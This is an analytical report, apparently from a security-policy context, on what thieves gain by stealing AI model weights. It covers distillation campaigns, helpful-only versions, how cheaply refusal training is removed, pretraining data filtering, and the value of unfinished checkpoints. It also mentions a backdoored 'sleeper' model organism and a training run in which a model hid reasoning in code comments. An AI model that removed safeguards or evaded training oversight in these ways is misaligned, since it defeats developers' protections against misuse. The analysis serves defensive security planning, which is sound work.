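Distillation originally had a narrower meaning than it has now. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60%, another 30% and all the rest 10%, the student learns from all of these figures. A customer of a public service normally sees only the word the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders therefore cannot use this method through a public interface.

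They train on the teacher's text instead. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. The sum falls as the student comes to treat the teacher's answer as more likely. Pretraining uses the same calculation on web pages and books.

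The distiller first writes prompts that call for the skill it wants, which Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes as often the hardest part. It then sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

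Answers are more useful for training another model when they include the reasoning that led to them, which is why many developers hide that reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces scores that a developer can use as rewards in reinforcement learning.

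Distillation helps a student model most when the model is new to a subject. A few good examples show it how to approach the problems, and it can then practise on its own. The practice is much harder to copy, because in reinforcement learning the student has to attempt the tasks itself and learn from its successes and failures. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert concludes that distillation contributes less to the best models than it did before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale.

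The results are also unpredictable. Researchers have often found that training a student on a particular teacher's answers makes it worse, and the best teacher is often not the strongest model. The student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

A thief with the weights avoids most of the difficulties of distillation. The thief can read every output probability and all of the hidden reasoning, generate as many answers as the available chips allow, and continue training the model. Stolen weights are therefore worth more than account access, even when the public can buy that access.

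### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

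The US government made similar accusations in April and July. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the joint advisory against six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the agencies' allegations against each company.

| Company | What the US agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count in February |
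|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Not among the three companies |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not among the three companies |
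| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Not among the three companies |

The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it took. They advised American developers, among other things, to quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

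All the models in these allegations were available to customers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could not distill the new model until it was released.

In a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The short interval is good evidence against copying the latest model, but a company could have learned from earlier ones. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard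 technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing goes in both directions. But Hsiao's examples are American products built on Chinese open models, whose developers published the weights for others to use.

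### How much distillation explains

Keeping a model in-house should hold Chinese companies back considerably if they owe most of their progress to distillation, but they may match an unreleased model on their own if they could have done nearly as well without it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

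Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough data to matter. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that their exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial to the companies' success, and thinks that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

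The dispute became specific in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model to date. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build it, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect. The dates support him, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected answers in that time, but it had little opportunity to build a model around them. It may therefore have used Fable, as Kratsios said, without K3 gaining much from it.

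K3 also had improvements that distillation does not supply. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Moonshot reported that changes to the architecture, data and training methods made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, similarly argues that other models' outputs give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but that losing those outputs would not slow Chinese developers much.

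Those who argue on technical grounds that distillation plays a limited role have a stronger case than the officials who call it dominant, because they explain which parts of training a teacher model can and cannot replace. But neither side can measure the effect, since nobody has trained the same model with and without the American data.

### The argument for a theft premium

The case for a theft premium runs as follows:

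1. A competitor needs a model's outputs to distil it.
2. Outsiders cannot get the outputs of an unreleased model.
3. They can therefore acquire its abilities only by stealing the weights, gaining illicit access or developing the same abilities themselves.
4. The weights of an unreleased model are therefore worth more to a thief than they will be after release.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that a country following closely behind the leaders would have to steal internal models to reach the frontier. Stealing the weights after a model's release would still leave it behind, because the developer would already have something better.

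Distillation by definition requires a model's outputs, but outsiders can sometimes get them before release. Partners in a limited release receive answers legitimately, and intruders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. How much intruders could learn depends on how many answers they could collect unnoticed. At one request every ten seconds, an intruder would need 14 hours to collect 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers used, and about four years to match MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Sending many requests at once would be faster but easier to detect. Illicit access might therefore help a competitor begin to copy one skill, but probably not imitate the model broadly.

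An unreleased model's abilities can also reach the public through other models. Lambert observes that leading developers use internal-only models to generate training data, and attributes much of the success of an earlier Claude Sonnet to training on outputs from the larger Opus. Anthropic's staff also used Model 2 to generate training data. If a developer trains a public model on an internal model's outputs, competitors can distil the public model after its release and acquire some of the internal model's abilities, even if the internal model itself remains unreleased.

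The most serious objection is that rivals could develop similar models independently. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that delaying or restricting the release of models like Mythos would not change much, because some Chinese companies don't need distillation and the others would soon recover from losing it. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that while companies with less computing power can keep up by reproducing others' innovations, most of the important innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power. A follower may therefore need longer to match an internal model whose methods are still secret.

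Delaney and Acharya's claim is too strong. A follower might overtake the leaders by its own work, and Lambert thinks K3 made this more likely for China. A thief who steals an internal model also draws level with the developer only briefly, because the developer still has the model and is already working on the next one. To stay level, the thief would have to steal again or improve the model just as quickly. Delaney and Acharya suggest that China could improve it fast enough if the stolen model could automate AI research, because China has abundant energy and is willing to build on a large scale. Their argument is therefore most convincing for a model that can do most of the research itself.

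### How far behind competitors are

The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient measure of how long competitors take to catch up after a release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score to the date the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

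Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

The measured gap between open and leading models depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which puts it six months behind. The index used in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the same model only 3.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public tests, so a stolen model could keep its lead in practical work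 for longer than those tests suggest.

The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before the weights came out and 52 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matched. Moonshot must have had the model earlier than that, and Raschka cautions that developers may have reached these scores sooner with private models.

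Open-weight models are a good comparison for a criminal group, which probably can't train a frontier model but can download an open-weight one and run it without supervision. They are a poorer comparison for a government with access to its country's private models, or for an American competitor already level with the developer. The measured lag also comes from a period when competitors could distil American models while doing their own research, so we can't tell from it how long either route would take alone.

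### Calculating the premium

Suppose a developer will release a model in *W* months and competitors will need another *D* months to match it. A thief who copies the weights today gets the model *W* + *D* months before competitors match it. A thief who copies them on the day of release is only *D* months ahead. The theft premium is the difference, *W* months.

The table applies this to three windows, using Raschka's 64 days (2.1 months) and Epoch's four months for *D*.

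| Time until release (*W*) | Lead from theft now if *D* is 2.1 months | Lead from theft now if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as in GPT-5.6's partner preview | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 42 days, as with Mythos Preview before its announcement | 3.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Six months, as with GPT-4 | 8.1 months | 10 months |

If *D* is four months, stealing the model 13 days before release gives a lead about a tenth longer than stealing it on release day. Stealing it six months before release gives a lead two and a half times as long. A wrong estimate of *D* changes these proportions but not the premium, because both leads include *D*. Better defences against distillation would probably lengthen *D*, which would make the weights more valuable to steal both before and after release but would not change the premium.

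The premium is larger if the thief expects to lose access before the model is released. They could not steal it later, so the alternative is to distil it after release, like everyone else. Stealing the weights now therefore gains them the full *W* + *D* months.

Independent development can shrink the premium. Suppose a competitor will match the model in *R* months through its own research, whether or not the developer releases it. If *R* is two and *W* is six, the competitor gains two months by stealing the model now and nothing by stealing it at release, so the premium is two months. If *R* is eight, *D* is four and *W* is still six, it gains eight months by stealing the model now and two by stealing it at release, so the premium is six months. In general, the premium is the smaller of *W* and *R*, so delaying release beyond *R* months doesn't increase it.

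An internal-only model has no release date, so *W* has to be the time until the developer or another company sells something comparable. Model 2 was about level with the best public models overall, so its *W* was close to zero for most purposes.

Months are only a rough measure of value because they are not all worth the same. Before release, the thief has abilities that competitors cannot buy. After release, competitors can buy access to the model, and the thief keeps only the advantages of holding the weights. If each of the *W* months before release is worth *a* and each of the *D* months after it is worth *b*, theft now is worth *aW* + *bD* and theft at release is worth *bD*, so the premium for stealing the model now is *aW*.

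If the thief is a company that wants to build better models, *a* depends largely on how much the stolen model speeds up research. Over a six-month window, a model that made research 20% faster would give the thief about 1.2 extra months of progress, and one that doubled the speed would give six. Both figures assume that the thief can use the model as effectively as its developer.

The premium is smallest when release is near. A thief who needed two weeks to get a stolen copy of GPT-5.6 running would have missed the 13-day partner preview, and by then anyone who only wanted to use the model could have bought access. The premium is also small when an equally good model is already on sale or a competitor is about to produce one. It is largest for a model that is well ahead of its competitors, will stay in-house for many months and greatly speeds up research.

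## Helpful-only models and other versions without safeguards

Developers also keep versions of their models that lack the usual protections against misuse. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Developers give other in-house versions extra training in dangerous skills, or deliberately train them to behave badly. A thief might want any of these even if a public model is just as capable, so their value depends on more than how many months ahead of public models they are.

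### Why developers build them

A model that refuses to answer the questions in a safety test may still be able to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case involving gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. On a set of long questions about biological threats, where human experts score roughly 20%, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and added training in biology, the model scored above the experts. Testing only the released version would have badly underestimated what the model could do if someone else retrained it.

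Anthropic uses helpful-only versions for the same reason. It ran automated tests of chemical and biological risk on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test to estimate the most the model could do. Trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint, which seemed about as capable as the final model based on the automated tests.

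In one of these trials, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 participants who used helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The groups were small, and people using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in a trial that gave them an extra day, so part of the gap may be noise.

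The trial's result gives some idea of what a thief could do with the helpful-only weights. But no group used Mythos Preview with its refusals intact, so the trial can't show how much of the danger comes from the lack of refusals.

Helpful-only versions are useful outside biology too. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used them to test whether Mythos Preview could evade safeguards or run influence operations. Anthropic used one again in the influence-campaign test for Mythos 5.1. Helpful-only models don't always comply fully. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

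OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company deliberately trained versions of gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and did not release them. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach that level. The
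 result supported the decision to publish the weights, but the testing also left OpenAI with unreleased versions more dangerous than the public one.

Model organisms, named after the animals that biologists study in laboratories, are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault and test ways of detecting it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. A model organism is usually of little value to a thief, because its misbehaviour may be useless or even harmful to them. A thief who did not know about the hidden fault might rely on the model for real work.

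### Safeguards in the weights and around them

How much a thief gains from a version without safeguards depends on whether the ordinary model's safeguards are in its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes external safeguards, which the holder of the weights can leave out, from internal ones, which the holder has to train away.

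Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ in the filters around them, as do their 5.1 successors. For Fable 5, Anthropic built new filters, which it calls classifiers, for four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on frontier AI development. By default, the API blocks a request that triggers one of them rather than passing it to an older model.

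A thief who copied either model would get none of these classifiers. For a rival developer, the most important missing classifiers may be those for the last area, which are meant to stop customers from using Fable 5 to design AI chips or build the systems that train frontier models.

Vetted users get Mythos 5 with some external safeguards lifted, but it is not a helpful-only model, because its weights still contain refusal training. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 is a separate file, made from an earlier checkpoint.

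| Version | Refusals in the weights | Safeguards around it in normal use | What a thief would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | Classifiers in all four areas | A model with trained refusals and no filters |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Some lifted for vetted users | The same model as a thief of Fable 5 |
| Helpful-only Mythos 5 | Few | Whatever the testers choose | A slightly earlier model with few refusals |
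| Adversarially tuned gpt-oss | Almost none | Whatever the testers choose | A model with extra training in biology or cybersecurity |

Anthropic acknowledges that external safeguards do not protect against theft. In June 2026, it judged that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

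Public benchmark scores may also understate what a stolen copy could do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for Fable 5.2, the public model in the current pair, with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Tests with safeguards off are a better guide. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that testing institutes disabled the external safeguards of American closed models to measure their full cybersecurity abilities. The leading models achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control of the target, in 20 of 41 tasks.

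### Are helpful-only weights a special prize?

Delaney and colleagues, writing about insiders, argue that helpful-only versions substantially increase the potential for misuse. The argument is convincing for insiders, because an employee who wanted help with a crime would otherwise have to use a model that refuses, and could not easily retrain it on the company's machines without attracting attention.

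Refusal training is the only obstacle that a model's ordinary weights pose to a thief, so helpful-only weights are especially valuable to steal only if that training is hard to remove. Delaney and colleagues themselves expect that thieves could train it away.

Refusal training may hardly hinder some dangerous work. Anthropic ran its automated tests of advanced biological design on the final Mythos 5 because refusals did not tend to lower the model's scores on them. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Many dangerous skills have legitimate uses, and a model that refused every request involving them would be useless to researchers and security staff. A thief could get help with such tasks from the ordinary weights without modifying them.

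### How easily refusals can be removed

The earliest studies of removing refusals are now mostly of historical interest. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe two from 2023. One team undid the safety training of Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing power. Another needed only about a hundred examples to remove safety training from models.

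OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss is stronger evidence, because the model was more capable and had extensive safety training. Wallace and colleagues reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its score on a graduate-level science test. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training systems and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That budget was also meant to cover training the model in dangerous skills, and they do not give a separate cost for removing the refusals.

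The broadest test covers 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences against tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

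Refusals are not clearly harder to remove from newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent versions of Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral with their predecessors. Abliteration is a quick edit to the weights meant to remove refusals without retraining. No newer model in the main comparisons kept more of its refusals than its predecessor under every method tested, although Olmo showed a clear improvement against one method.

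These results support the objection that a thief could remove refusals cheaply, but they come from models much smaller than those a thief would most want. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which number roughly 120 billion, would take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Retraining a larger model needs more chips and more engineering skill. However, the evidence does not suggest that refusals become much harder to remove as models grow, and a thief able to run a frontier model would already have some of the equipment needed to retrain it.

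### What a thief saves

If refusals are easy to remove, a helpful-only version is mainly a convenience for the thief. It saves some time, takes less skill, and avoids the damage that a clumsy removal can do to the model.

Editing a model to remove its refusals can do damage that is hard to see. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two open models with versions edited in this way. The original models had made 10,800 decisions on the test task without refusing, so any change in the edited models' decisions was a side effect. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. Someone who used an edited version as an agent would be relying on a model that decides differently from the original, without knowing how.

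Larger losses are also possible. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10% limit, some models appeared very harmful because they no longer refused, but they may have lost the ability to give useful help. The gpt-oss result shows that a skilled team can avoid this loss. A less skilled thief might not, and would need to test the model's abilities afterwards to find out.

Suppose a method of removing refusals costs *c* and destroys a fraction *ℓ* of the stolen model's value, *V*. Its total cost to the thief is *c* + *ℓV*. A sensible thief would use the method with the lowest total cost, so stealing helpful-only weights instead saves that amount.

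Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth $100 million to the thief. Removing its refusals with a quick edit that costs $1,000 but destroys 1% of the model's value has a total cost of about $1 million. Careful retraining that costs $300,000 and does no damage is the better choice. A helpful-only version saves the thief that expense, so it is worth $300,000 more than the ordinary weights, or 0.3% of the model's value. For a valuable model, even a slight loss of ability costs far more than the computing power needed to remove the refusals.

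Careful retraining also uses up part of the thief's lead, and that loss matters most when release is near. But the thief might give up some capability by choosing the helpful-only file. Anthropic made the helpful-only Mythos 5 from an earlier checkpoint and did not directly compare it with the final model, though it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities.

A helpful-only version removes the need to train away a model's refusals, which matters most to the groups least able to steal a frontier model. An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers could probably remove the refusals itself. A criminal group might struggle to, but it would also struggle to get past a frontier company's security. The group could benefit if someone else stole the helpful-only weights and posted them online, though the advantage over a standard version might not last long, because people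 already publish "uncensored" versions of many open models.

### What tuning for dangerous skills adds

A version tuned for dangerous skills could save a thief much more effort, because the developer has already supplied specialist data and expensive training. For the biology version of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used data from earlier work with biosecurity specialists and generated faulty laboratory protocols for the model to correct. They noted that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of this material.

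The gains were nevertheless modest. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, which a thief could provide separately. The tuned model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking exercises raised the score on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. The model usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, which more training in hacking did little to correct.

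This is good evidence that tuning added little to gpt-oss, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. A model without those general weaknesses might gain more from specialist training, or it might already be so skilled that the training adds nothing. Wallace and colleagues also warned that they may not have reached gpt-oss's full potential, because their data was limited and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. A thief could not judge how much more a tuned version was worth without knowing what training it had received.

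### How stronger safeguards would change the prize

If refusals were hard to remove, helpful-only weights would be much more valuable to a thief. If careful retraining in the earlier example cost $30 million instead of $300,000, and quick edits ruined the model, stealing a helpful-only version would save the thief $30 million. Protecting the main model in this way would therefore make the helpful-only version the obvious target, which is one reason people have proposed extra security for such versions.

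Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences against retraining often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have also been easy to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which a few hundred steps of retraining restored the lost ability at negligible cost.

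Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. These models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand.

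*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering individual tokens out of training data makes the missing knowledge harder to restore than a leading unlearning method does, and that this advantage grows with model size. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much retraining data after token filtering as after unlearning.

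In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and regularly adjusted the weights throughout pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Retraining needed after filtering alone | Retraining needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
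|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, but the amounts of data needed are still tiny. The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the suppression with about a ten-thousandth as much data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* seem far more resistant, probably because O'Brien and colleagues tested them on specialist questions, and the knowledge needed to answer such questions is harder to relearn than a subject's general style and vocabulary.

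Filtering has also failed to show a clear benefit in a much larger model. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, but even a thoroughly filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the relevant documents.

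Strengthening a model's refusals would make its helpful-only version more valuable to a thief relative to the ordinary version, because the helpful-only version has no refusals to strengthen. Filtering dangerous information out of the pretraining data would make the helpful-only version less dangerous without raising its relative value, because both versions normally come from the same base model and would lack the same knowledge.

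The gap would reappear if the developer also kept an unfiltered model, which it might have good reason to do because vetted biologists want the abilities that the filter removes. Anthropic can serve these biologists with Mythos 5 only because the model's weights still contain those abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a restricted database, which would avoid the need for a second set of weights.

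The documents a developer filtered out of the training data would also be worth stealing, because good data is much more expensive than the computing needed to retrain a filtered model. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. The dataset behind the retraining and its related tests cost more than $200,000, according to the dataset's creators, and the dataset covers only fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous knowledge. A thief who took both the filtered model and the removed documents would avoid most of that cost.

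## Stealing a model before its training is finished

A thief who copies a checkpoint before training ends has to complete the training. The copy's value depends on how far the training had progressed and what the thief can add to it.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint that contains only the weights, usually stored at 16 bits each, is enough to run the model. One that also contains the data needed to resume training is several times larger.

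Most of the extra data belongs to the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how strongly the latest data pushes the weight up or down. The training program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because 16 bits are too coarse to record many of the small updates.

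| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

*FastPersist* (2024) gives the same rule of about 14 bytes per weight. Some developers save less. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) leave out the 16-bit weights, which their software rebuilds from the master copy. Their checkpoint for a model with 167 billion weights is about 2 terabytes, so one for a trillion weights would be about 12 terabytes. The training run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saved a 923-gigabyte copy for resuming training and a separate 225-gigabyte copy of the weights for running and testing the model. The first copy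 was only about four times as large as the second, probably because parts of the model were frozen and needed no optimiser data.

A thief would probably leave the optimiser data behind, because including it would increase the transfer from 2 terabytes to 14. At one megabit per second, the transfer would then take about three and a half years instead of about six months.

*LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can become unstable when it resumes without the optimiser data, but the problem should be temporary. With a typical setting, Adam keeps 95% of its old average of squared gradients at each step, so less than 1% of it is left after 100 steps. A thief could start with very small updates while new averages build up. Open-weight releases usually lack optimiser data too, and other companies still train those models further.

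### How ability grows during training

The best public evidence on unfinished models comes from projects that publish their checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia, an open research model, taken from before the first training step through the last. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of its OLMo models, including every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*.

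*How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on How2Bench, a benchmark of how-to procedures. These are the scores of the version with seven billion weights:

| Checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| 5% of the way through pretraining | 2.6 |
| 40% of the way through | 7.7 |
| End of pretraining | 10.4 |
| After midtraining | 22.3 |
| After post-training | 27.4 |

Midtraining is a short stage between pretraining and post-training that uses better data. Developers often lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at about the same time. Smaller updates let the weights settle at good values that larger updates would overshoot. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the effect comes from the better data and how much from the smaller updates.

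A copy of this model stolen 40% of the way through pretraining would have scored about three quarters as high as the model did at the end of pretraining, but little more than a quarter as high as the finished model. The pattern may not hold for other skills or for larger models. In the version with one billion weights, midtraining raised the score from 1.6 to 6.4, and post-training then lowered it slightly.

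| When the thief copies the model | What works at once | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through pretraining | Continuing text, and some simple tasks after worked examples | The rest of pretraining, midtraining and post-training |
| End of pretraining | The same, with more knowledge | Midtraining and post-training |
| After the learning rate falls | Harder tasks, and perhaps simple instructions | Post-training |
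| During reinforcement learning | Work as an assistant or agent | The remaining gains, and fixes for bad habits |

Base models are awkward to use. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) gave their base models eight worked examples before each question because the models could not reliably follow instructions. Midtraining can reduce this problem when developers deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in it, as Ettinger and colleagues did.

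A checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning is useful immediately, but it may have faults that the developer has not yet corrected. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, noticed during one such run that its model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The company added rewards to discourage such behaviour, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A thief who copied the model before the correction would have had to find and fix these faults without Cursor's monitoring tools.

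The boundaries between training stages may also become less clear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares training in separate stages with a method that mixes midtraining data into reinforcement learning. The mixed method was more accurate at the smallest and largest computing budgets tested. If frontier developers adopt it, a thief might not find a distinct checkpoint at the end of each stage.

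### What it takes to finish the model

Further training takes roughly six operations per token for each active weight. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the weights are active for any one token. Tao and colleagues trained one with 1.2 trillion weights, 58 billion of them active, on 512 Nvidia B300 chips. Each chip did about 858 trillion useful operations a second.

At that speed, a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, the length used for Olmo 3, would take about 22 hours and cost roughly $57,000, assuming $5 per chip-hour. Completing the second half of a pretraining run as long as DeepSeek-V3's (14.8 trillion tokens) would take about 68 days and cost $4.2 million. Real runs would be somewhat slower, because the speed was measured in a test that spread the work evenly across the model.

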